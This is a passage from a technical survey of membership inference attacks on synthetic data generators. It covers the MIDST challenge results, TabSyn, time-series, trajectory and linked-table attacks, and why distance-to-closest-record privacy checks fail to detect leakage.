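At an FPR of 10%, this attack identified 20.4% of members for TabDDPM and 22.0% for ClavaDDPM, compared with 24.9% and 22.4% for the surrogate attack on the same test models. The figures for this attack slightly overstate its performance, because the best of several combinations of features and classifiers was chosen using the same five models it was tested on. In the challenge, where entrants could not select a combination this way, it identified 20% of members for ClavaDDPM and took second place.

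CITADEL & UQAM, the runner-up in the black-box single-table track, combined several attacks, including DOMIAS and RMIA. DOMIAS divides the synthetic density at the target record by the reference density. RMIA divides the target record's likelihood under the target model by its average likelihood under reference models, which corrects for records that are likely under every model. It then computes the same ratio for many random records. The score is the share of random records whose ratio is lower than the target record's by a set margin.

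The third ingredient was the distance from the target to the synthetic rows, measured by Gower distance, which suits tables that mix numbers and categories. For each numerical column, it takes the difference between two rows as a share of the column's range, and for each categorical column, it counts 0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't. The Gower distance is the average of these values over all columns. If two transactions differ by 500 in an amount column with a range of 10,000, have the same type and went to different banks, their Gower distance is (0.05 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.35.

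The team fed all of these scores, together with the record's own numerical values, to a classifier built from decision trees. Zamanlooy and colleagues later removed the inputs one by one. On the bank transactions, DOMIAS, RMIA and the distances each did little better than guessing, and the attack succeeded only when the classifier combined them. On hospital records of people with diabetes, the distances alone were enough. An auditor who ran the three attacks separately on the bank data would have wrongly concluded that the table was safe.

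However, in the tests by Zamanlooy and colleagues, the ensemble's DOMIAS component used about 800,000 transactions as reference data, 40 times as many as the target model had trained on. Few outsiders would have so many real records from the same bank.

### Results of the challenge

The challenge attracted 71 participants and over 700 submissions. The table gives the final results the organisers reported. Guessing would identify 10% of members.

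| Track | Winner | TPR at 10% FPR | Runner-up | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | Tartan Federer | 46% | Yan Pang | 39% |
| White-box, linked tables | Tartan Federer | 35% | None | – |
| Black-box, single table | Tartan Federer | 25% | CITADEL & UQAM | 22% |
| Black-box, linked tables | Tartan Federer | 23% | *MIA-EPT* | 20% |

In their text, Wu and colleagues report development scores of 0.36 for the white-box single-table track and 0.45 for linked tables. They probably swapped the two scores, since the single-table attack scores higher in both their table and the organisers'.

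In the single-table track, access to the weights nearly doubled the share of members caught. Without the weights, attacks still caught 25% of members, two and a half times the share expected by chance. A publisher who keeps a diffusion model private and releases only the synthetic table therefore removes much of the risk, at least from known attacks. In several of Chen and colleagues' tests on GANs, by contrast, the released samples revealed about as much as the generator's weights.

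The linked-table results probably understate the risk, because the poor scores reflect the attacks submitted more than the safety of ClavaDDPM. Entrants in these tracks had the same information about transactions as in the single-table tracks, plus the other tables, so they should have done at least as well. Mahyar and colleagues point out that no entrant made meaningful use of the extra tables. In the white-box track, only Tartan Federer clearly beat guessing, even though every entrant also had the synthetic output and could have entered a black-box attack that caught 20% or more.

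The challenge also tested single transactions rather than whole clients. The 20,000 training transactions came from about 5,300 clients, an average of nearly four each. Most of the non-member transactions therefore came from clients who had other transactions in the training data. The score of 46% does not measure how easily an attacker could discover that the bank used any of a client's records.

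These results all come from one dataset with a few columns, and the organisers did not attack other types of generator. They say the results can't show whether diffusion models leak more than the alternatives.

### TabSyn: safer, or only less studied?

Most entrants in the single-table tracks attacked TabDDPM, and the few who attacked both TabDDPM and TabSyn did better against TabDDPM. Shafieinejad and colleagues left open whether TabSyn's structure protects it or whether researchers know less about attacking models that work in a latent space.

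TabSyn looks highly resistant in later white-box tests. Cheng and Bahmani's attacks on it had AUCs below 0.51, even when the attack network was trained on labelled members. SecMI's errors were slightly lower for non-members than for members, the opposite of what the attack assumes. Cutting the credit card data to 12,330 rows, which had made TabDDPM very vulnerable, made no difference to TabSyn.

Mahyar and colleagues adapted the Tartan Federer attack to TabSyn. They converted each row into its latent representation with TabSyn's encoder, added 500 noise samples at each of seven levels, and gave the 3,500 losses to a neural network trained on ten shadow models. They ran equivalent attacks on TabDDPM and on TabDiff, a newer diffusion model that works on the columns directly and masks categories instead of replacing them at random. The table shows the share of members each attack caught at an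 FPR of 10%.

| Dataset | TabDDPM | TabDiff | TabSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions (Berka) | 38.8% | 25.8% | 13.6% |
| Grocery orders (Instacart) | 80.6% | 17.8% | 10.8% |
| Census records (California) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 11.2% |

A simple classifier that tried to tell TabSyn's rows from real ones was right only 51% to 52% of the time, so poor synthetic data does not explain the difference. Mahyar and colleagues suggest that the encoder compresses each row and so discards the details that could identify it. Cheng and Bahmani similarly suspect that members and non-members are too similar in the latent space to tell apart, but they did not test this.

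Other evidence, however, suggests that TabSyn is vulnerable. In the benchmark that Ward and colleagues used for Gen-LRA, TabSyn had one of the highest average AUCs under attacks that used only synthetic and reference rows. *MIA-EPT*, which also works from the output, identified 15.0% of TabSyn's members on the bank data. That is less than for TabDDPM, but slightly more than the white-box attack of Mahyar and colleagues identified on the same dataset, although the tests used different models. An attacker with the weights can always generate synthetic rows and attack those, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is not using all the information available to it.

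Latent spaces do not always protect image models. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, also runs its diffusion process in a latent space. When Joseph and Hoshen trained it further on small sets of images, a version of SecMI adapted to latent spaces had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.84, and their own attack reached 0.85 to 0.91. These AUCs are high because they trained the models long enough to overfit heavily, but the results show that attacks on the loss can work in a latent space.

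The attacks on TabSyn may also have missed some memorisation. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) found that latent diffusion models memorise more in some regions of the latent space than in others, depending on how strongly the decoder distorts distances there. A loss that treats every region alike could miss this. The attacks by Cheng and Bahmani and by Mahyar and colleagues also tested only the diffusion part of TabSyn. The autoencoder also trains directly on the real rows, for 4,000 passes in Cheng and Bahmani's case, and may reconstruct them better than unseen rows, which neither paper measured.

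TabSyn's diffusion network therefore seems to reveal little through its loss, but this does not make its synthetic tables safe to publish, let alone its weights. Zamanlooy and colleagues left TabSyn out of their 2026 experiments for this reason, and describe developing strong attacks on latent-space models as an open problem.

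## Time series, patient histories, trajectories and linked tables

Most of the attacks described so far score one row at a time. That suits a table with one row per person, but a bank customer has many transactions, a patient may have several hospital stays, and a phone user leaves a new trajectory every day. An auditor of such data must decide whether to test the membership of one event, one sequence of events or one person.

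### Events, sequences and people

A test on single events can understate what an attacker could learn about the person behind them. Suppose an attack on single bank transactions has an AUC of 0.60. An attacker who knows 25 of a client's transactions can add up their scores. The signal grows 25-fold, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only fivefold. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the errors are independent, and the client's transactions were either all in the training data or all outside it, the AUC rises to 0.90. At an FPR of 10%, the attack would catch 69% of clients, compared with 18% of single transactions. The real gain would be smaller, because one client's transactions resemble each other and so do the errors on them. Hilprecht and colleagues saw a similar effect when they attacked sets of 100 images instead of single images.

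A row-level test can also count a correct inference as a mistake. For example, a bank client may pay the same unusual rent every month, with three payments in the training data and a fourth left out. An attack will probably give the fourth payment a high score because the generator has learned the other three. The test counts this as a false positive, even though an attacker would be right to conclude that the bank had used this client's records. The MIDST challenge sampled single transactions, and many clients had transactions both inside and outside the training data.

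The same problem affects differential privacy. *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2020) points out that the guarantee is hard to interpret when one user contributes several time series. If the guarantee covers single rows with ε = 1, it implies only ε = 25 for a client with 25 rows, which is almost no protection.

Some generators treat a person's whole history as one record. In *CEHR-GPT*, Pang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on the records of about 2.3 million patients of a New York hospital system. Each record is a sequence of codes that starts with the year of the first visit, age, gender and race. The visits follow in order, each with its diagnoses, drugs and procedures, and special codes give the number of days between them. The average history had 16 visits. The researchers held out 75,000 patients for privacy tests,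 applied a published set of privacy metrics and judged the risk to be low.

That is plausible for the average patient, because the snapshot of the model they used came from only the second pass through a very large dataset. It is less reassuring for unusual patients, because the program starts each history with the opening codes of a randomly chosen real patient and lets the model continue. A rare combination of age, gender, race and year can therefore appear in the output only if a real patient had it. A similar leak revealed the presence of one Dutch person in the Adult data.

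### Comparing whole sequences

The simplest way to attack a sequence is to turn it into one wide row. Zhumagambetov and colleagues flattened each intensive care stay into 2,592 columns, one for each measurement at each time point. For most of their attacks, they used principal component analysis to reduce these to 40 combined columns.

Compression can remove the evidence an attack needs. The analysis keeps the combinations of values that vary most across the synthetic patients, such as generally high or low blood pressure. A short, unusual spike in one patient's heart rate contributes little to that variation, so it may be lost even if the generator memorised it. Zhumagambetov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the number of components affects their results.

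Flattening also makes distances sensitive to timing. Suppose one patient's heart rate is 80, 80, 120, 80 over four hours, and a synthetic patient's is 80, 120, 80, 80. Both have one spike, but comparing them hour by hour gives differences of 0, 40, 40 and 0. Dynamic time warping avoids this by matching points in order while allowing one point to match several consecutive points in the other series. It uses the matching with the smallest total difference, which is zero here because the two spikes can be paired.

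The Fréchet distance also accounts for the order of the points, but it uses the largest difference in the best matching instead of the total. If a second synthetic patient has heart rates of 85, 85, 125 and 85, the distance from the real patient is 20 by dynamic time warping and 5 by the Fréchet distance. The Fréchet distance suits trajectories, where it measures the greatest distance between matched points on two paths.

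Neither distance is always better than an hour-by-hour comparison. If the generator has copied the exact hour of a patient's spike, a distance that ignores timing misses that clue. Published tests on time series give little guidance on which to use. In their main text, Zhumagambetov and colleagues mention dynamic time warping only in a figure, as part of the label for one attack.

### Generators of intensive care data

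Zhumagambetov and colleagues carried out the broadest test of medical time series generators to date. They trained four models on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records:

- GHOSTS is a GAN designed for irregular hospital measurements. The researchers also tested a version that processes the output further to make it more realistic.
- HALO is a language model that converts measurements into discrete codes and generates them in order.
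- KoVAE is a variational autoencoder that describes how a patient changes over time with a linear rule in its latent space.
- Diffusion-TS is a diffusion model that separates each series into a trend and repeating patterns. Unlike the diffusion models for tables, it predicts the clean series at each step instead of the noise.

They varied the training set size, up to about 21,000 stays, and generated 20,000 synthetic stays with each model. Their attacks used synthetic data, either alone or with reference data. The attacks included the Monte Carlo attack, attacks based on distances to the nearest synthetic records, DOMIAS with two density estimators, and a classifier trained to separate synthetic records from reference records.

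When generators were trained on more than 500 stays, no attack did better than chance on any of them. Below that size, results varied by attack and generator, and Diffusion-TS was the most exposed. Some attacks already failed at around 100 stays while others still succeeded, so an auditor who ran only one attack could have greatly underestimated the safe training-set size.

The researchers also measured overfitting directly. They calculated the average distance from holdout stays to their nearest synthetic stay and subtracted the same average for training stays. The difference should be close to zero if the generator has not overfitted. With fewer than 250 training stays, Diffusion-TS had the largest difference, which grew as the training set shrank, consistent with its higher vulnerability to the attacks.

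Reference data from other American hospitals, 8,348 stays in the eICU database, worked about as well as reference data from the same hospital, so keeping all of that hospital's real records secret would not have protected the small training sets. With either source, Diffusion-TS and KoVAE were highly vulnerable to the calibrated distance attack and the kernel version of DOMIAS. The hospitals follow comparable protocols and use similar software, so the result may not hold for a hospital in a country with different practices.

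### Whether the results show anonymity

Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that synthetic clinical data "can be regarded as anonymous under reasonable and verifiable conditions", and call 500 training samples a moderate requirement. Their own controls are a good reason to doubt this conclusion.

In the controls, the attacks received the real training data in place of the synthetic data. Every member then had an exact copy in the table, so a working attack should have found members easily. The classifier and the flow-based version of DOMIAS still failed with more than 250 training stays, so their failure on synthetic data above that size is not evidence about the generators. The calibrated distance attack also fell to chance at 16,000 stays, which is surprising because each member was at distance zero from its own copy.

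Other attacks passed this control, so the study has some power to detect leakage. When the researchers supplied only 80% of the training records, the kernel version of DOMIAS and a version without reference data became much weaker. Exact copies are also the easiest form of memorisation to find. A generator may instead produce several patients who each share part of a real patient's history, and the controls do not show that the attacks can detect these subtler traces.

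The researchers first suspected that the number of dimensions explained the poor results. They rejected this explanation because attacks on the patients' fixed attributes, which GHOSTS and HALO can also generate, showed a similar pattern. However, there were only five of these attributes (sex, age, marital status, length of stay and race), and many patients share most of them, so attacks on them might fail for a different reason. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who combined the attributes with the time series would have more information than in either test.

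The study also left out white-box attacks and shadow models, which can find leakage that simpler attacks miss. The main results are average AUCs, and the researchers set their decision threshold at the median score, which flags about half of all stays. Neither the AUCs nor the results at that threshold show whether an attacker could identify a small number of patients with very few false positives.

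The results show only that simple black-box attacks could not identify the average stay in this dataset when the model was trained on more than 500 stays. The figure of 500 is not a general safety threshold, and Zhumagambetov and colleagues do not present it as one. They note that they trained on only one dataset, that attacks give only a lower bound on the risk, and that better attacks will probably reduce the safety margin. They recommend testing each model before release.

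### Earlier results near chance

A generator that appears to resist an attack can be much more vulnerable when trained on less data. Lin, Jain and colleagues attacked DoppelGANger, their influential GAN for time series, after training it on daily page views of Wikipedia articles. The attack was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they cut the training set to 200 series, the attack's accuracy rose to 99.5%.

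The second figure shows that the attack can detect strong overfitting, which makes the first figure more informative. A better attack might still have found members in the larger training set. The records were also web pages, so the experiment did not measure a risk to people. Lin and colleagues concluded that data holders should train on more records, although a common way to protect privacy is to release a smaller subset.

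A similar figure for TimeGAN, another GAN for time series, is much weaker evidence. In *Evaluating generative models for synthetic financial data*, Hounwanou, Ntakirutimana and Gaba (2025) trained it on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. A classifier built with shadow models guessed membership correctly 51.1% of the time for TimeGAN, 52.4% for a variational autoencoder and 56.8% for ARIMA-GARCH, a classical statistical model. The authors interpret this as strong privacy for TimeGAN and partial memorisation by ARIMA-GARCH.

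The design supports neither interpretation. The index is public and contains no individuals' records. The researchers cut it into overlapping windows of 30 days, so neighbouring windows share 29 days and are nearly the same record. They trained on the first 70% of the period, up to around 2016, and used later years for validation and testing. If the non-members came from those later years, an attack could have separated them from members by market conditions alone. That may explain the score for ARIMA-GARCH, which has only a handful of parameters and can hardly memorise thousands of windows. Without a control on an overfitted model, the 51.1% is evidence only that this classifier failed.

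### Trajectories made from real traces

Some trajectory generators transform a real person's trace, rather than starting from noise, and release the result as synthetic. Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026) call these blurring models in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*. They studied two GANs of this kind, LSTM-TrajGAN and exGAN, whose developers had used a user-linking test to argue that the models protect privacy. In this test, a neural network learns to identify the person who made each trajectory.

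LSTM-TrajGAN's developers trained the linking network on real check-ins by 193 New York users of the app Foursquare. The network matched 94% of the real test trajectories to the right user, but only 46% of the transformed ones. Cherigui and colleagues reproduced this result but argue that it exaggerates the gain in privacy. Transformed trajectories look different from the ones the network was trained on, so it may fail even if they still reveal the user. They trained a new network on transformed trajectories, and it identified the right user 76% of the time. Guessing among 193 equally active users would be right about 0.5% of the time.

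They then designed a membership attack, which works as follows:

1. The attacker divides a set of reference trajectories into three parts and trains a blurring model of the same type as the target on one of them.
2. The attacker transforms the second part with this model and leaves the third part out.
3. For trajectories from both of these parts, the attacker measures the distance to the closest transformed trajectory. Those that went through the model should be closer.
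4. The attacker sets a threshold halfway between the average distances of the two groups.
5. The attacker measures the distance from the target trajectory to the closest released one, and labels the target a member if the distance is below the threshold.

One version of the attack used the Fréchet distance between the paths. Another also compared other features, such as the type of place visited. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew only a quarter of the target's visits, and one who had no reference data and used the released trajectories instead. The table shows the attack's accuracy on the Foursquare data and on Geolife, a collection of GPS tracks centred on Beijing.

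| Data and model | Path only | Path and other features | Same, a quarter of visits known | Same, no reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare, LSTM-TrajGAN | 88.3% | 98.5% | 81.8% | 98.5% |
| Foursquare, exGAN | 74.0% | 80.0% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| Geolife, LSTM-TrajGAN | 83.3% | 94.5% | 79.0% | 95.0% |
| Geolife, exGAN | 83.3% | 91.5% | 76.5% | 93.3% |

Removing the reference data made little difference to the attack's results, except for exGAN on Foursquare, where results varied widely between repetitions. An outsider could therefore attack such a release using little more than the release itself and knowledge of the model's design.

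Unlike attacks in the rest of the literature, this one tests whether a trajectory was among the inputs that the model transformed, not whether it was in the training data. The attack could succeed even if the model had memorised nothing, because each output stays close to its input. Cherigui and colleagues sometimes describe the problem as memorisation of the training data, but their experiment does not test that. Either way, the release exposes the person whose trajectory was an input.

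These results do not apply to generators that start from noise. The researchers also trained one such generator, the diffusion model TrajGDM, but could not use this attack on it. Its output was much less useful on Geolife. The road map reconstructed from its trajectories had an average error of 1.67 km, compared with about 0.13 km for both blurring models. A publisher who chose a model by usefulness alone would have picked one of the blurring models, which leak their inputs.

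The paper reports only accuracy, so it is unclear how many members the attack would identify at a low false positive rate. The attack also scores each trajectory separately, although each Foursquare user contributed about 16 on average. Combining a user's trajectories might reveal their membership more clearly.

### Testing a whole user in linked tables

Databases often spread one person's records over several tables. Ward and colleagues developed the MT-MIA attack for this case in *Finding Connections*. The attack represents the database as a graph, with rows as nodes and links between rows as edges. A customer and all their transactions form one connected piece of the graph, and the attack tests whether the whole piece was in the training data.

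If the data holder always puts a customer's records into the training data together, identifying any one of them as training data reveals that the others were included too, so the customer's risk depends on their most exposed record. This does not hold if the holder samples single transactions, as in MIDST. It is also less clear when customers share rows, for example in a table of products that many of them bought.

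MT-MIA needs only the synthetic database and its layout:

1. The attacker trains a graph neural network on the synthetic database. The network passes information along the edges and summarises each synthetic user as a list of numbers. One part of the summary describes the user's main row and another describes the linked rows. The network also learns how much weight to give the linked rows.
2. The training has no membership labels. Instead, the network learns to reconstruct the main row and the sum of the linked rows from the summary, so the summary has to retain information about both.
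3. The attacker uses the same network to summarise the target user's real records.
4. The score is the negative distance from this summary to that of the closest synthetic user. A higher score suggests membership.

MT-MIA is the nearest-record attack from earlier sections, applied to a learned summary of a user instead of a row. Ward and colleagues illustrate its advantage with an invented database in which members have 100 transactions each and non-members have one. Attacks on single rows did no better than guessing, while MT-MIA had an AUC of 0.999. This shows that the network can detect the number of transactions, but it is not evidence of memorisation, because the members and non-members come from different populations.

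The tests on real data are more informative. Ward and colleagues trained three generators on 1,000 users from each of three public databases and compared MT-MIA with the best of three attacks on the users' main rows. RelDiff, like ClavaDDPM, is a diffusion model for linked tables. The TPR columns give the share of members identified before the first false positive.

| Generator and data | AUC, main row | AUC, MT-MIA | TPR at zero FPR, main row | TPR at zero FPR, MT-MIA |
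|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM, California census | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0% | 7% |
| ClavaDDPM, Airbnb | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0% | 1% |
| ClavaDDPM, Airlines | 0.69 | 0.66 | 7% | 17% |
| RelDiff, California census | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0% | 15% |
| RelDiff, Airbnb | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0% | 3% |
| RelDiff, Airlines | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0% | 0% |

MT-MIA often had a lower AUC than the simpler attacks, but it identified more members with no false positives. With RelDiff on the census data, it found about 150 of the 1,000 members this way, while the best attack on main rows found none despite its higher AUC.

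The TPR at zero FPR is a fragile measure because it depends on the single highest-scoring non-member. In Ward's fuller results, the 7% for ClavaDDPM on the census data has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points over three runs. The 15% for RelDiff is steadier, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

The third generator, RealTabFormer, leaked little under MT-MIA, mainly because it reproduced the links between tables poorly. On the Airlines data, it scored only 0.06 out of 1 for matching the number of linked rows per user.

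The part of a user's records that exposed membership also differed between databases. For ClavaDDPM on the census data, an attack using only the summary of the linked rows identified 18% of members with no false positives in the best run, while an attack using only the summary of the main row identified none. On the Airlines data, the main-row attack identified 36% and the linked-row attack almost none. In both cases, combining the summaries worked less well than using the better one alone. A data holder can run all three versions, but an outsider would not know which to trust.

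Tests on linked rows alone can be especially misleading. Ward and colleagues scored each linked row by its distance to the closest synthetic row and got an AUC of 0.51 on both the Airbnb and Airlines data. For the same rows, scores based on the whole user gave AUCs of 0.79 on Airbnb and 0.66 on Airlines. On the census data, however, the row-level test did better, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.69.

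It is unclear how much of MT-MIA's advantage requires a graph neural network. The simpler attacks in the main comparison used only one row per user, and Ward and colleagues did not try summing the scores of all of a user's rows. MT-MIA also uses no reference data, which a data holder would have. Attacks using shadow models could be stronger still, but they are hardly practical here. Training RelDiff once took 48 hours on a fast graphics processor, so training 1,000 copies on it would take about five and a half years.

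### Using linked tables to attack one row

FERMI, an attack by Mahyar and colleagues, tests whether a single row, such as one bank transaction, was in the generator's training data. The attacker uses linked tables about other people to build the attack, but needs only the target's own row to run it.

FERMI extends the Tartan Federer attack, which feeds a diffusion model's losses on a record to a neural network. The attacker trains some shadow models on transactions alone and others on a merged table, where each transaction also has columns from linked tables, such as account details. Losses from the merged-table models separate members from non-members more clearly. The attacker therefore trains a neural network to predict these losses from those of the single-table models, and a classifier to recognise members from the predicted losses. To test a row, the attacker computes the single-table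 target model's losses on it and passes them through the network and then the classifier.

The table gives the share of members that the attack correctly identified at a false positive rate of 10%, when the attacker had access to the model's weights. In the last column, the attacked model was itself trained on a merged table, and the attacker knew the target's linked columns.

| Data and generator | Single-table attack | FERMI | Attack on a merged model |
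|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions, TabDDPM | 39% | 57% | 88% |
| Bank transactions, TabDiff | 26% | 39% | 43% |
| Grocery orders, TabDDPM | 81% | 91% | 99% |
| Grocery orders, TabDiff | 18% | 26% | 53% |
| Census records, TabDDPM | 64% | 72% | 99% |
| Census records, TabDiff | 51% | 75% | 87% |

FERMI improved on the single-table attack in every row of the results. Mahyar and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 53%, which was for TabDiff on bank transactions, where the TPR rose from 25.8% to 39.4%. FERMI stayed close to chance against TabSyn on all three datasets, even when the model was trained on merged tables.

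The last column measures a different risk, because the attacker targets a different model and knows more about the person whose membership is being tested. Data holders who join their tables before training can increase this risk, because the extra columns make each row more distinctive. The model's losses then rise on non-members but stay close to zero on members.

FERMI can also work without access to the target model's weights by using surrogate models instead. In this setting, it raised the share of members identified from 35% to 42% for TabDDPM on the census records.

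FERMI does better even though it gets no extra information about the target. Mahyar and colleagues explain that a perfect classifier could do equally well with the single-table losses, but that the linked tables help a real classifier learn which patterns matter. They tested this by training the first network to reproduce the single-table losses instead of predicting the merged ones. The attack then identified 66% of members in the census data, about the same as without that network. The extra layers therefore do not explain the gain, and the earlier single-table attack had not used all the available signal.

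FERMI still scores single rows. Mahyar and colleagues do not add up the scores for a client's transactions, so even the 57% for bank transactions may understate how easily an attacker with the weights could tell whether the bank had used that client's records.

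## Distance-to-closest-record checks compared with attacks

Many publishers of synthetic data check the distance between synthetic and real records instead of running attacks. The distance to closest record (DCR) of a synthetic record s is its distance to the nearest training record:

DCR(s) = the smallest d(s, x) over all training records x

A DCR check measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one, then usually reduces these distances to one number for the whole table. The nearest-record attack measures a similar distance from each real record to the nearest synthetic one, which gives every real person a score.

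### Three uses of one distance

The pass-fail test needs holdout data. The publisher measures the distance from each synthetic record to its closest training record and finds the 5th percentile, which is the distance that only the closest 5% fall below. The publisher then does the same for the holdout records. The synthetic table passes if its 5th percentile is at least as large as the holdout's. The test allows synthetic records to come about as close to training records as other real people's records do, because some real people resemble each other by chance.

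Publishers and researchers also use the mean distance, mostly to compare generators, and treat a higher mean as more private. The third use is to measure the share of synthetic records that are closer to a training record than to any holdout record. If the training and holdout sets are the same size and the generator has not overfitted, this share should be about 50%. Zamanlooy and colleagues often had 20,000 training rows and 10,000 holdout rows, so their ideal share was two thirds.

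Suppose a hospital trains a generator on patients aged 24, 50, 61 and 70, and holds out patients aged 30, 48, 66 and 75. The generator produces four synthetic patients:

| Synthetic age | Nearest training age | Distance | Nearest holdout age | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 47 | 50 | 3 | 48 | 1 |
| 58 | 61 | 3 | 66 | 8 |
| 67 | 70 | 3 | 66 | 1 |

Two of the four synthetic patients are closer to a training patient than to a holdout patient, so the share is an ideal 50%. The mean distance is 2.5 years, which is hard to interpret without a comparison. With so few records, the 5th percentile is effectively the smallest distance. That distance is 1 year for the synthetic patients and 2 years for the holdout patients (from 48 to 50), so the table fails the pass-fail test despite its ideal share.

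Two related checks often accompany DCR. The nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides a synthetic record's distance to the nearest training record by its distance to the second nearest. For the synthetic 25-year-old, this is 1/25, or 0.04. A ratio near zero means the record is close to one isolated person, whom an attacker might single out. The identical match share (IMS) is the proportion of synthetic records that exactly match a training record, and a synthetic table passes if this proportion is no higher than the holdout data's.

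The result can depend on dataset size and on how distance is measured. A record's nearest neighbour tends to be closer in a larger dataset, so a fair comparison needs training and holdout sets of equal size. *CoRTeC* (2026) draws a random subset of the training data equal in size to its test set of 6,513 rows. *Mimicking clinical trials with synthetic acute myeloid leukemia patients* splits its training data into four parts for the same reason. To measure distance, it sorts every number into ten bins and counts how many columns differ. Binning discards information about closeness, since two similar ages on either side of a bin boundary count as being as different as 20 and 80. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) leaves categorical columns out of the distance.

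Some distance-to-closest-record checks use no holdout data. Wang, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* that these checks are not enough, because overfitting can be detected only by comparing training records with other real records. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that a small distance can also be a false alarm where real people's records are tightly clustered.

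### Why publishers use these checks

DCR checks are attractive mainly because they require no extra model training, whereas the shadow-model attacks of Yao and colleagues used 2,000 generators for each person tested. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a company that releases synthetic versions of billions of records and refreshes them every week. Training shadow models before each release would delay the data until they had lost much of their value. MOSTLY AI, which sells software for making synthetic data, runs automatic similarity tests every time a customer generates a table.

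Platzer and Reutterer (2021) gave an early account of the holdout approach in *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*. Platzer worked at MOSTLY AI. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) surveyed twelve synthetic data companies in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* and found that seven used DCR. Almost all twelve claimed that their products complied with privacy laws, although no established standard links a distance to a legal requirement.

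Claims based on these checks vary widely. Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021), in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, list DCR under "copy protection" and test membership separately. Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, go much further, writing that if no more than 50% of synthetic records are closer to the training data, the table contains nothing that could help an attacker guess whether someone was in it. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) concludes that its generator leaks no individual training records, even when trained on only 30, because no synthetic rows lie at or near distance zero. The lack of such rows is evidence against verbatim copying but reveals little about membership, and attacks tend to work best on small training sets.

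In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, an expert panel discouraged the use of current similarity metrics because they don't measure whether an outsider could identify someone. The panel recommended measuring what an outsider could infer about membership and personal attributes.

### Tables that passed and still leaked

Yao and colleagues tested whether a synthetic table that passes a distance-to-closest-record (DCR) test is safe. They used nine setups, combining three generators (BayNet, CTGAN and IndHist, which samples each column independently) with three datasets (Adult, the British census and a Portuguese bank's marketing records). In each setup, they attacked the 100 training records with the highest Achilles scores, using extended-TAPAS, which counts synthetic rows that match the target in subsets of columns. They also applied the 5th-percentile DCR test and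 a stricter test that required a table to pass DCR, NNDR and IMS together.

In seven of the nine setups, every table passed both tests. The other two setups used BayNet. On the census data, 12% of its tables failed the combined test and 1.1% failed the DCR test. On the bank data, 0.4% failed the combined test and none failed the DCR test. Yet in most setups, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of the targets, and for some it exceeded 0.8.

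When Yao and colleagues excluded the 12% of census tables that failed the distance-to-closest-record check, the attack worked as well on the rest as on the full set. A publisher who used the check to choose which table to release would have gained no protection against this attack.

Records other than these targets, which were chosen because they were unusual, also leaked. In the attack on all 1,000 training records for BayNet on Adult, described earlier, 54 records had an AUC of at least 0.8 and 200 had at least 0.6, yet every synthetic table passed both tests. Chance can't explain these AUCs, since with 1,000 test tables an AUC of 0.6 is more than five standard errors above 0.5. Yao and colleagues also tried every percentile from 0 to 10 as the threshold, and all the tables still passed.

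One likely reason is that a generator can pass the check because most of its rows are unrealistic, even if a few reveal that someone was in the training data. IndHist ignores the relations between columns, so it produces many combinations of values that no real person has. These rows lie far from the training data and raise the percentile.

Synthetic data from diffusion models can also pass a DCR test and still leak membership. Yao and colleagues trained ten TabDDPM and ten ClavaDDPM models on the Czech bank data and attacked them with the methods that won the MIDST challenge. All 20 synthetic tables passed the DCR test. Using only the synthetic data, the attack identified more than 5% of members without a false positive on most tables, and more than 10% on some. With the model weights, it identified more than 20% for all ten TabDDPM models and for more than half of the ClavaDDPM models.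 The results from synthetic data alone are the fairer comparison, because a DCR test examines only the published table. Each attack was tested on only 200 non-members, so finding no false positives is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1%.

The evidence against the mean distance is weaker. For BayNet on Adult, AUCs ranged from about 0.5 to 1 with no relation to the mean DCR. But the tables compared came from almost identical training data, differing by one person at a time, so the mean would be expected to vary little. For the diffusion models, the correlations between the mean distance and the share of members identified ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. If a larger distance meant more privacy, these correlations should have been negative. But with only ten models per correlation, even a moderate relationship could have been missed.

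Extended-TAPAS assumes an unusually well-informed attacker, so an AUC of 0.8 should not be treated as the risk from an ordinary outsider. That assumption does not make the DCR check more informative, because the tables passed it regardless of how well the attack worked.

### Why a unique value escapes the distance

The distance-to-closest-record check fails most clearly on the CTGAN record described earlier, which belongs to the only person from the Netherlands in Adult. The country's appearance in a synthetic table revealed that this person was in the training data, yet all the tables passed the check.

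A simplified example shows why. Suppose that the distance is the number of columns in which two records differ, and that the table has 15 columns, as Adult does. A synthetic row has the Dutch value but otherwise describes a fairly typical American office worker:

| Compared with the Dutch synthetic row | Columns that match | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The real Dutch person | 6, including country | 9 |
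| The most similar American in the training data | 11, not including country | 4 |

The row's DCR is 4, because its nearest training record is the American's. If the generator had written "United States" instead, the row would have matched that record in 12 columns and had a DCR of 3. The value that exposes the Dutch person therefore makes the row look slightly more private.

Comparing with holdout data doesn't solve this, because the pass-fail test checks only whether the closest rows are unusually close, and this row is not among them. Yao and colleagues confirmed that in the real tables, the rows with the Dutch value were not the closest to the target.

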